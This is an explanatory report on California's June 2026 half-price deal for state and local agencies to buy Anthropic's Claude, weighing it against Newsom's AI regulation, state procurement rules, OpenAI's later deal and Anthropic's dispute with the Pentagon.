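# Regulating AI companies while buying from them: Governor Newsom and California's Claude deal of June 2026

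## What Semafor reported, and who regulates and buys AI in California

Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) is a two-paragraph item in the news site's 1 July technology newsletter. It covers two announcements by Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. On 25 June, his administration opened a public dashboard that tracks job losses linked to artificial intelligence. On 29 June, he announced that every state agency, city and county in California could buy Claude, the AI assistant made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, at half price.

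Semafor reported that Newsom was expanding the use of Claude across state agencies while starting to track the jobs that AI eliminates. It described this as part of a "political conundrum sweeping state capitols," in which politicians are trying to rein in technology companies even as they rely more and more on AI products. It added in parentheses that Newsom is preparing to run for president in 2028 and has to avoid alienating the country's most powerful companies and donors before then.

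Only the claim about Newsom's two announcements has direct support, since both are on the public record. Semafor did not name another state capital or contract, or give a figure for how much any government depends on an AI company. It also did not name a donor, or a decision that Newsom had changed to please one. Its claims about state capitals and donors may well be right, but the item gives no evidence for them. The evidence it does give is about whether people are losing their jobs to AI.

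Part of that evidence comes from Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments, and Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI spending to monthly headcount at 21,559 American firms. The third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted. The other two thirds showed no detectable change. Semafor summarised the result fairly. It is less clear whether AI caused the growth, because adopters were already larger and growing faster before they bought any. The study compares early adopters with later ones to try to correct for this, but Fortune cautioned in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) that the heaviest spenders were smaller companies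 that might have been growing anyway.

The rest of Semafor's account comes from the state's dashboard, but it is less precise than its source. Semafor reported rising unemployment claims among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. The California Governor's Office's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) reported no statewide rise in claims from AI-exposed occupations, meaning jobs in which current AI can do or speed up many of the tasks. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations after ChatGPT came out in 2022, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

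Even if both sets of figures were beyond dispute, they would not show whether Newsom goes easier on Anthropic because the state is its customer. The dashboard also does little to restrain the industry, since it counts unemployment claims and puts no duty on any company. Semafor left out the sharper contrast between the purchase and the laws Newsom has signed to bind AI developers. The best known of these is SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

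The Bloomberg columnist Erika D. Smith noticed the tension before Semafor did. On 22 May, more than five weeks before the Claude announcement, she described Newsom as walking "a very fine political line" in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (Smith, 2026). She contrasted his boasts about California's economy with the public's growing worry over what the state's AI companies are doing to people's livelihoods. In December, Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, attributed the state's dependence on AI companies to the tax it collects on their stock. Smith's column predates the deal and Walters's rests on tax revenue, which is some reason to doubt that the purchase of Claude created the tension.

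### Newsom, his successor and Anthropic

Newsom was elected governor in 2018, took office in January 2019 and will leave in January 2027 because California limits governors to two terms. On 3 November 2026 voters chose another Democrat, Xavier Becerra, to succeed him. Becerra, a former state attorney general and federal health secretary, defeated the Republican Steve Hilton. In *It's official*, Kuang (2026) thought the state unlikely to depart much from Newsom's policies, noting that the two men agree on housing and clean energy. Becerra will inherit the agreement with Anthropic and the state laws that regulate it.

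Newsom has not declared a run for president. Datoc (2026) reported in *Newsom says AI regulation should be 'table stakes' for any 2028 candidate* that Newsom said in mid-November he had not made a decision. Reporters who follow him treat the campaign as virtually under way. He does not appear to see a contradiction in his record on AI. Miller (2026) reported in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?* that Newsom, speaking at the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, praised California as a national leader in both developing and regulating the technology.

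Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Its AI models and the assistant built on them are both called Claude, and the assistant takes instructions in ordinary language. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) lists drafting and summarising documents and analysing information among the tasks the office expects state workers to use Claude for. Some departments were already using Claude before the agreement, including the Department of Motor Vehicles, which used it for customer service.

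Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep its products out of military contracts, after a dispute over contract clauses that barred the military from certain uses of its systems. Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* reported that Newsom responded in March with an order under which California reviews such federal labels and makes its own decision about whether to do business with the company. When the state expanded its use of Claude three months later, the purchase could therefore also serve as a gesture against President Trump, and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* presented it that way. A governor may buy from a company for reasons that have little to do with needing its product, which makes it harder to infer dependence from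 the purchase.

### Regulator, customer and tax collector

Most governments that regulate frontier AI developers do so from a distance, but California regulates developers based in the state. The governor's office counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there, and their investors and many of their employees live in the state too.

California regulates AI companies partly because no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier developers. Other state legislatures are acting too, and Curi (2026), in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, cites a count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states. California's rules have more influence than most because companies want access to its market, and following one set of rules everywhere is simpler than running a separate product for one state. For this reason, Axios expected in *California cements its role as the national testing ground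 for AI rules* that American AI companies would treat California's requirements as a de facto national standard.

The state buys AI for the same reason as any very large organisation. Its agencies answer letters, process claims and maintain a great deal of old software, and AI tools could make that work faster. The state also collects income tax on the shares that Californians receive as pay. CalMatters (2026) reported an estimate that stock pay at some of the biggest technology companies supplied about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025.

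The purchase is the easiest of these three relations to end. If California canceled every Claude subscription, it would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, because the company's employees pay tax there. A state such as Illinois, which regulates frontier developers but is home to far fewer of them, has less of this interest even if it buys the same software.

### Who does what in Sacramento

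"California" is a loose name for the actor in all this, since different people do the regulating and the buying.

The legislature, made up of an Assembly and a Senate, passes bills, and the governor signs or vetoes them. The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each house, but it almost never does. The governor can also issue an executive order, a written instruction to state agencies that needs no vote. An order cannot by itself create new law for private companies, but it can affect them indirectly by changing what agencies demand of their suppliers. Several policy specialists told Axios that Newsom's March 2026 order on AI contracts might lack strong legal force but would influence companies anyway, because they all want the state's business. A company can avoid a purchasing condition by not selling to California, while SB 53 applies to a frontier developer whether or not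 it has a state contract.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) runs the state's central technology purchasing. Its director, Chris Given, is also the state's chief information officer. CDT negotiates terms and lists products on a portal called Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS), and individual departments decide whether to buy them. CDT reports to the governor through the Government Operations Agency.

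The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, enforces SB 53 and can sue a large developer that breaks the law for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who cannot dismiss the attorney general or order a case dropped. This independence is the strongest safeguard separating the state's role as Anthropic's customer from its role as the company's regulator.

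Elsewhere, regulation and purchasing are less separate. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also uses Claude. According to the governor's announcement of 29 June, Cal OES is working with CDT to scan and patch state code with Anthropic's tools. CDT, which arranged the discount with Anthropic, must also recommend to the legislature each year how to update SB 53, which regulates Anthropic. Neither arrangement is improper, and an office that knows the product may give better advice about it. But if the purchase did affect regulation, these two offices would be sensible places to look.

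### Whether buying changes regulating

There are reasons to think that buying from a company changes how a government regulates it, though they don't all suggest the same effect. A department that builds its daily work around Claude would find it expensive to leave, a condition known as lock-in, so officials might hesitate to impose a rule or penalty that could raise the price or drive the supplier away. Officials who spend months with Anthropic's engineers could also come to see the industry's problems as the industry does. In the extreme, this becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it oversees. But a large customer can also influence its supplier. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that California was using "procurement as a policy lever", with access to the state's market as the reward for responsible practices.

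Comparing how California treated AI companies before and after 29 June 2026 would not by itself show whether the purchase affected regulation, because other things changed over the same months. Public alarm about AI grew, and an NBC poll cited by Walters found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A state can therefore become stricter after a purchase even if the purchase itself encourages leniency. Some agencies were also using Claude before that date, which makes the comparison less clean.

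Comparing companies partly avoids this problem. The agreement of 29 June is with Anthropic alone, while SB 53 covers its competitors too. If being a supplier makes the state favour a company, one would expect exemptions or delays that help Anthropic and do little for OpenAI or Google. Leniency that helped all of them equally would be better explained by tax revenue, donations or ordinary lobbying. The comparison will become less useful as CDT adds other companies' tools to the portal.

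Curi described California as largely aligned with the AI companies it regulates, and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed two bills that Newsom signed in September, on outside bodies that check whether developers meet safety standards. The companies may have shaped the bills to suit themselves, or they may have come to accept rules they once resisted. Anthropic's endorsement does not prove that a law is soft, since in Massachusetts it backed a bill requiring independent evaluations of AI models every four months, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

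Some kinds of influence would also be much easier to see than others. A veto is public, and the governor explains it in a written message. Successive versions of a bill show how it was amended. But an attorney general who decides against opening an investigation usually announces nothing, and a CDT official who decides against making a recommendation leaves no record of having considered it. The evidence from Newsom's own decisions is limited in any case, because he had only one season of signing and vetoing bills between the deal and the end of his term, and that season closed on 30 September 2026.

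## What California bought from Anthropic

The agreement of 29 June set a price for Claude, but the announcement mentioned no order for a set amount of software. Anthropic also trains state workers for free in addition to giving the 50% discount, according to the California Governor's Office. Its developers give technical help and advise agencies on how to fit Claude into their work. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) confirmed that cities and counties also get the free training and support.

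Neither office stated the full price before the 50% discount, so the discount is hard to value. A buyer as large as California could expect to pay less than list price anyway. The free help also benefits Anthropic, because its developers get to know agencies that may later buy much more. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) called the deal a commercial win for the company, which gains a prominent government customer to cite when selling to other large organisations.

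### How an agency buys Claude

The contracts on CDT's SITeS portal took effect on the day of Newsom's announcement, according to CDT's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). They are meant for low-risk office work, which CDT defines broadly to include drafting, translation, scheduling, research and data analysis.

CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* explains how to order. A department under the governor's direct authority reads the contract and its instructions, then fills in a risk assessment for its intended use. If it rates the use as low-risk, it keeps the assessment on file and can order. If it rates the use as moderate-risk or high-risk, it must send the assessment to CDT and wait for a review. For high-risk uses, it must also consult CDT. The department then places its order on the state's Form 20A. Cities and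 counties use the same form, but CDT only encourages them to assess the risks.

Part of the time saved therefore comes from CDT checking less. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* reported that the state would evaluate deployments case by case under its AI policies. For ordinary office work, the department that wants the tool does the evaluation. An auditor can ask to see the assessment later, but by then staff may have been using Claude for months.

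Departments could get Claude before SITeS existed, but it took more effort. In July 2025, CDT's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) described how departments could buy AI tools through the state's existing cloud computing contracts, with Claude on Amazon's cloud as an example. They could also use an online store of pre-approved cloud products, which then had few AI tools. Otherwise, a department could contract directly with a vendor or reseller, but it had to submit a risk assessment and follow all the state's usual AI purchasing rules. The State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* describes those rules, which run from preparation before the purchase to reporting after the award. In the same July notice, CDT said it wanted central contracts that would let departments buy with just a purchase order, and SITeS is the result.

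Local governments were also buying Claude on their own. Govly's *Claude 3 AI Software Licenses* (2025) records that Orange County gave Anthropic a $72,000 contract for Claude licences from August 2025 to July 2028. The county awarded it without competition. A county could now order through the statewide contract at half price.

CDT chose its SITeS suppliers through a tender. On 12 December 2025 it invited companies to negotiate, with proposals due on 20 January. According to BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025), a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site, CDT amended the terms at least six times and moved the deadline to 31 March. A second notice, BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025), refers to the "selected Proposer(s)", so CDT could choose more than one winner. The notices don't list the bidders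 or explain how CDT chose among them. Still, the tender was open to Anthropic's competitors, which is some evidence against the idea that the deal was simply a favour from Newsom.

Two accounts of why California made the deal also conflict with the dates. CDT opened the tender three months before Newsom's March 2026 order on AI contracts, though The Next Web described the deal as the first major agreement to come out of that order. CDT instead cited a 2025 order on making government more efficient. The tender also opened before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the state cannot have started looking for an AI supplier to defy the Trump administration.

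### What the state uses Claude for

In June, the governor's office named five uses of Claude. Agencies seem to have begun all five before the agreement, so they did not result from the discount. Some, such as repairing the state's software, go well beyond the office work that SITeS is for, and agencies may have paid for them in other ways.

The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude to improve customer service and shorten waiting times, but the governor's office did not explain how. Claude might answer drivers' questions directly or draft replies for staff to check, and a wrong answer would do more harm if it went straight to a driver.

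The description of how the Department of Health Care Services uses Claude is vaguer still. The department, the country's largest Medicaid agency (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes), uses Claude for "internal workflows" to help the people it insures. Those workflows could include summarising a policy manual or preparing a decision on whether someone qualifies for coverage, which carry very different risks.

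The governor's office has published no measured result for either department. Its August progress report, *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026), repeated the June descriptions almost word for word, though it gave figures for other projects. A trial of shared recruitment across departments cut the time spent screening and interviewing candidates by 75%, and 15,000 taxpayers used a new quick form for sales tax. Six weeks was too short to judge the discount, but the departments had been using Claude for longer. Since the office published good figures for other projects, it probably had none for Claude.

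CDT and Cal OES use Anthropic's Claude Security and Claude Code to protect state software. The tools scan code for security weaknesses, help staff decide which are most urgent, and help write fixes. This should be the easiest of the five uses to measure, since staff could count the weaknesses they found and fixed. The governor's office gave no count, though it might have good reason to keep one private.

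Anthropic may be covering some of the cost of this work. StateScoop reported that in June the company launched a $15 million cyber defence programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that California and Texas were the first states to join. The programme gives public agencies credits to spend on Claude. If CDT and Cal OES use those credits, California is receiving help from Anthropic as well as buying from it, and the state's spending would understate how much it uses the company's products.

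#### Engaged California

Engaged California, which Newsom launched in 2025, is an online platform where the state asks residents to discuss a policy question and look for common ground. In the pilot, people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires left 2,500 comments over six months on how to rebuild. The state then used the platform to ask its own employees for ideas on efficiency. By August 2026 it was running the first round open to every Californian, on AI policy and AI's effects on the economy and workers.

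The governor's office said only that the state used Claude to "facilitate" the platform. An obvious use would be to group and summarise the thousands of comments, but the office did not say whether Claude did this. The number of comments measures how many people took part and does not show whether Claude helped.

The missing detail matters more in the current round because Californians are telling the state how it should handle AI, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. If Claude summarises their comments, the officials who write the rules will be using a regulated company's product to learn what the public thinks. Even if the summary were unbiased, residents who want stricter rules would have a reason to distrust it. The state could reduce this concern by publishing the comments alongside any summary, or by having a second company's model summarise them too.

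#### Poppy

Poppy is an AI assistant that state workers built for other state workers. The state began testing it in September 2025 and used Claude in its development. Staff can choose from prepared questions for common government tasks, and Poppy's web searches focus on official California sites. CDT's *Terms of Service for Poppy* (2025) restrict it to official business.

Poppy is a separate product from Claude. According to CDT's *Meet Poppy*, it gives staff access to leading models from several companies and lets them compare the answers side by side. CDT charges departments $8 per user per month, or a flat monthly fee of $7,500 to $50,000 for a shared allowance. The lowest flat fee equals the price of about 940 individual subscriptions, so it makes sense only for large departments or heavy use.

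CDT warns staff that Poppy can be "confidently wrong" and that rewording a question can change the answer, and it tells them to check anything they use in a decision. It also bans them from entering confidential information such as health records, criminal records and federal tax data. The Department of Health Care Services therefore could not use Poppy for work that involves patients' records. CDT asks users for feedback to help measure Poppy's effect on their work, but its page for departments contains no results.

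Poppy carries the least risk of making the state dependent on Anthropic of any item on the list, because a department that uses it can switch to another company's model without buying new software or retraining its staff. Departments that buy Claude directly run more risk of lock-in.

### Cost, length and data

Neither the governor's announcement nor CDT's July statement included a total cost. There may not have been one, because spending depends on how many agencies order Claude and how much their staff use it. Two other public contracts give a rough sense of scale. Orange County's works out at $24,000 a year. LAist reported that California State University renewed its ChatGPT contract with OpenAI at $13 million a year for 675,000 users, or about $19 per user. An office worker who used Claude all day would probably cost much more than a student who asked occasional questions, so multiplying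 the university's per-user figure by the number of state employees would probably give too low an estimate.

The two offices did not give the length of the contract either. Starbridge (2025), a company that tracks government tenders, summarised the December invitation as expecting a three-year term with two optional one-year extensions. If CDT kept to that plan, the agreement with Anthropic runs until mid-2029 and could last until 2031. Becerra, as governor, would then decide whether to extend it.

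Starbridge also noted that bidders had to meet requirements on security and where they store data. The announcements did not cover what Anthropic may do with the information state workers type into Claude. Under CDT's standard clauses, the *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), the state keeps ownership of any government data it adds to a vendor's training data. CDT's 2025 guidance also required departments contracting directly with an AI vendor to include the state's cloud and AI terms. The Claude contract probably has similar protections. CDT posts each SITeS vendor's contract on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website, so a department can check the clauses before it orders.

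### Whether the deal was "first-of-its-kind"

Newsom's office called the agreement "first-of-its-kind", and most news coverage repeated the phrase. The description is true only in a narrow sense, since Maryland made a similar deal with Anthropic in 2025. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, used the same phrase for an agreement offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 (GSA, 2025).

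The office also made a more precise claim, that Claude was the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies through SITeS. This is accurate, but the SITeS contracts took effect that same day, so the same would have been true of whichever product CDT listed first. In August the office overstated the claim by calling Claude the first such tool "available to all state employees". Employees can use Claude under the agreement only if their department has bought it.

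Newsom had already reached agreements with other large AI companies before the Claude deal. In August 2025 he announced that he had agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft to teach AI skills in public high schools, community colleges and the California State University system. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies to prepare Californians* (2025), more than two million students could benefit. That figure counts students with access to the programmes, and far fewer may have taken a course.

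None of the companies charged the state for what it offered. Google gave students access to its course on writing instructions for AI, and gave teachers access to another course. Adobe provided teaching materials and wider access to its design software. IBM offered online training and planned regional AI laboratories with the community colleges. Microsoft had already taught college staff a series of classes on AI, cybersecurity and its own assistant, Copilot, when Newsom made the announcement. Schools could choose whether to take part.

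California paid for none of this, but the companies could still benefit, because students who learn on a company's software may go on using it at work and ask employers to buy it. Google also agreed to keep helping state agencies adopt AI. So ten months before the Claude deal, the state already had close relations with an Anthropic competitor that SB 53 would soon regulate as well. That makes it harder to treat Anthropic as the one favoured company.

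### The case for the deal, and the doubts

CDT's main arguments for SITeS are that it saves time and money. Tiffany Angulo, who runs CDT's statewide technology purchasing, said that buying through a single agreement does both and lets departments concentrate on using the tools. The claim about time is credible, at least for low-risk uses, because the new procedure removes most of the steps. CDT took more than six months to get from the tender to the first contract, but it had to do that only once.

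The claim about cost is harder to check without the full price. Departments can also buy Poppy from CDT for $8 a month per person, which includes models from several companies. That might be the better choice for a department whose staff mostly need help with drafting. Claude at half price makes more sense for staff who need features that Poppy lacks, or who work with information that isn't allowed in Poppy and can get clearance to use it elsewhere.

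State workers might reasonably fear that software that speeds up their work will eventually reduce the number of jobs. Newsom says AI "should not replace the human work of government", and CDT said the same in a July statement. These are statements of intent, and a later governor with a budget deficit could take a different view. The state's labour rules protect workers somewhat more firmly. In its 2025 guidance, CDT told managers to work with their labour relations staff and meet any duty to notify or bargain with unions before introducing AI tools. A union can therefore raise objections department by department, though it may have less time to do so as purchasing gets faster.

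### OpenAI joins in December

OpenAI reached a similar deal with California later that year. On 4 December 2026 it announced in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* that state and local agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its assistant for large organisations. Agencies pay no monthly fee per user and get 50% off usage charges. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026) reports that they need not buy a minimum number of accounts or commit to a set amount of spending. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*, reported that CDT had completed the agreement on 1 December and that it runs through SITeS. The agreement also lets government programmers build OpenAI's models into their own services.

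So the agreement with Anthropic did not exclude its largest rival. The *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalogue, lists six suppliers of general AI office tools across CDT's statewide contracts, though some may not sell through SITeS. If prices are similar, a department unhappy with Claude can now move to ChatGPT without running its own tender.

It is much less clear how many departments have bought either product. The August progress report listed the same Claude users as the June announcement and gave no number of orders or accounts. OpenAI had just begun selling through the portal, and scheduled an introductory online session for agencies on 10 December. On that evidence, the agreements made AI easier to buy, but nobody can yet tell how much more the state bought as a result.

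*OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) notes that California's attorney general had sued OpenAI only weeks before the company's deal with the state. CDT, which does not answer to the attorney general, signed the deal despite the lawsuit. Because the lawsuit came first, it cannot show whether a supplier gets gentler treatment. The attorney general's handling of the case from now on will be better evidence, since the state has just offered OpenAI's product to every agency, city and county in California.

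## The conditions California sets for companies that sell it AI

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI set a price, but a contract can also include conditions that no statute imposes, which a company must accept to make the sale. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, called procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector, because it is how the technology gets into government.

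Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argued that regulating through purchases is faster than legislation and harder to undo than ordinary policy. It is faster because an executive order needs no vote, but Becerra could rescind Newsom's orders on his first day in office. Only the conditions already written into signed contracts would be hard to remove.

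### The 2023 order and the purchasing rules

Newsom signed his first order on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) on 6 September 2023. He told agencies to find good uses for the technology and study its risks. Seven months later the state published purchasing guidelines. Government Technology reported that five state bodies wrote them, including CDT and the Department of General Services (DGS), which maintains the state's contracting manual.

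Many of the early duties applied to the departments buying AI. JD Supra's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* explained that a department had to prepare its data and test models before buying, and set up a team to keep evaluating the tool afterwards. The department also had to assess the risks using a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Vendors had to fill in a factsheet about any generative AI they offered. In 2024 the California Department of General Services warned that it would disqualify bidders who did not submit one.

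The state then moved vendors' duties into its standard contract terms. DGS and CDT invited vendors to comment on a draft at a forum in December 2024, according to Industry Insider, and the new policies took effect on 20 February 2025. As part of the change, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) retired the factsheet. Bidders must still tell the state in writing if they plan to supply generative AI or rely on it for important parts of the work. But under the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), failing to do so only "may" lead to disqualification. The state dropped automatic disqualification along with the factsheet, 16 months before the Claude deal, so the deal cannot be the reason.

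Other conditions are tougher. An early version of the standard clauses, the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, requires a vendor's AI not to discriminate and to be reasonably well designed to avoid harmful or unlawful effects. The vendor may not train its AI on the state's non-public data without written permission. It is also liable if a "hallucination" (false or misleading output with no basis in real data) damages the work it delivers. A business buying an ordinary AI subscription would struggle to get a vendor to accept that liability. Vendors cannot change the standard terms without the state's approval, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

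For riskier purchases, special provisions published by the California Department of Technology also require a vendor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and its AI's output, and to share the results on request. The state can audit both. The vendor must also put a digital watermark or similar label on AI-generated material that significantly affects what it delivers.

DGS requires these stricter clauses only when a risk assessment and a consultation with CDT point to moderate or high risk. They would not normally apply when a department buys Claude through SITeS for office work, but they should apply if the department used Claude to help decide who qualifies for health coverage. Departments rate the risk of their own uses, so the vendor's strictest duties depend on the judgment of the department that wants the product.

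DGS also requires departments to start the description of every such purchase in the state's contract register with "GenAI". The state should therefore be able to count its departments' Claude orders, but it has not published a figure.

### The order of March 2026

On 30 March 2026, Newsom signed a second order on buying AI. In a post on X quoted in the Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), he said the order would "actively make sure" that AI companies working with the state protect privacy and civil liberties. The order itself, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), commits the state to less than that.

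In its first clause, Newsom gave DGS and CDT 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against three kinds of misuse:

- **Illegal content:** the exploitation or distribution of material such as child sexual abuse imagery and intimate images shared without consent.
- **Biased models:** the use of models that show harmful bias, or that lack the governance to reduce the risk of it.
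- **Civil rights and free speech:** violations of rights including free speech, voting and human autonomy, and of protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

The clause provides for no testing of models or inspection of companies, and it sets no limit on acceptable bias. A certification would mostly be a company's own account of what it does. The state did not have to adopt even this requirement, because the recommendations "may" become part of its contracting process, and only where existing purchasing law allows. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

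Even a modest certification could cause trouble for a company that also sells to the federal government, because the Trump administration treats some anti-discrimination rules as a way of forcing ideological bias on AI. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warned in *California Issues Executive Order on AI Procurement* that vendors would have to meet California's civil rights conditions without conflicting with federal policy.

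The third clause could have more force. Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend, also within 120 days, how the state could avoid contracting with companies that have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Losing all state business would be a serious penalty, but the clause covers only companies that a court has already ruled against, and a ruling can take years.

The order's clause on labelling AI-made images concerns the state's own output and adds no duty for a vendor such as Anthropic. It gave CDT 120 days to issue best-practice guidance on how departments should watermark images and video that AI has generated or significantly altered. Newsom asked only for guidance, although Bloomberg Government described the clause as a mandate for agencies to use watermarks.

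In the fourth clause, Newsom told agencies to use more AI. They had the same 120 days to help employees get access to "vetted" generative AI tools and to expand training. They also had to develop a pilot app or website that organizes public services around life events, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. CDT and DGS were therefore working on new conditions for AI vendors while also working to widen access to the vendors' products.

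### Whether the standards applied to Claude

The recommendations were due on 28 July, at the end of the 120 days, but the Claude contract took effect on 29 June. The new certifications therefore did not exist when California made the deal, unless DGS and CDT had finished early and Newsom had adopted their advice without announcing it. Bidders also had almost no time to respond to the order, since their proposals were due the day after Newsom signed it.

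Newsom's March order asked only for recommendations, so The Next Web was wrong to report that it required companies seeking government contracts to demonstrate responsible policies. The Next Web also traced the Claude deal to that order. The deal does fit the order's clause on giving employees access to AI tools, but it cannot have come from a certification process that did not yet exist.

There is also no sign that Anthropic had to certify anything new. The California Governor's Office mentioned the March order only near the end of its announcement, as one of several earlier AI policies. Anthropic may have explained its safeguards during the negotiations, but Newsom would have had good reason to advertise a certification if the company had made one. Anthropic probably did have to accept the standard AI clauses, which the state had been using since 2025.

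The order required DGS and CDT to send their recommendations to the governor but did not require anyone to publish them, so the agencies may have met the July deadline privately. The state does not appear to have published the recommendations or a finished certification by early December. On 12 August, two weeks after the deadline, the California Governor's Office promoted the Claude deal in its progress report without mentioning new conditions for vendors.

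NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* gave a different account, attributing a surge in AI tenders after 28 July to the deadline and saying that agencies waiting for the new vendor rules "now had what they needed to move." But many of its examples came from police precincts, sewer systems and housing authorities. These are usually local bodies that the governor's order does not bind, so a surge in their tenders is poor evidence that the state had finished its rules.

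In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom cited the March order as background but gave no further instructions on vendor certifications. He asked instead for advice on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. The resulting report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the legislature adopted such standards, they would also apply to companies that don't sell to the state.

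The federal government published new contract terms for AI sooner than California, although Newsom's office had accused the Trump administration of dismantling contracting standards when he signed the March order (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*). Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that the General Services Administration issued a clause for federal AI purchases about a week before 6 October. Some people who had commented on the draft were relieved to have the clause but worried about how it would work in practice. Being first does not make the federal terms more protective, and California already had its 2025 clauses.

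### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Newsom's order also dealt with a dispute in which the federal government had used its buying power against Anthropic. Early in 2026, the company was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude in classified settings. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its systems for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet good enough to control weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology.

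The talks broke down. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hours later, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon.

Civilian departments dropped Claude as well. PYMNTS reported that the Treasury stopped using all Anthropic products, and that the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to move to other assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model.

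Anthropic said on 5 March that it had received the formal letter. The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, since it barred contractors from using Anthropic's technology in military work but did not forbid all business with the company. The difference mattered to Amazon and Google, which are both defence contractors and two of Anthropic's largest investors. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called Hegseth's wider ban "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. He thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract.

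He distinguishes ordinary purchasing from punishment. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did so, but by designating Anthropic, it also restricted what other companies could buy. The government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out that the government had not given the label to any Chinese AI company.

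Anthropic sued, arguing that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment and federal procurement law. The Pentagon answered that the case was about the military's ability to use the technology, not about speech. In late March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. According to The Next Web, she reasoned that the Pentagon meant to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, not to protect national security.

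Axios' *California becomes the testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reports that the government filed notice on 2 April that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A parallel case was under way in Washington, D.C. At the end of June, The Next Web still described the designation as blocked, but did not mention the appeal or the Washington case. The block is temporary and does not settle whether the designation was lawful.

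### California's own review, and the talks with Anthropic

Newsom issued his March order a few days after the judge's ruling. Its second clause directs the state's chief information security officer, who works in CDT, to review "any new designations" of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, DGS and CDT must issue guidance so that departments can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The officer may also examine other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response. The clause has no deadline.

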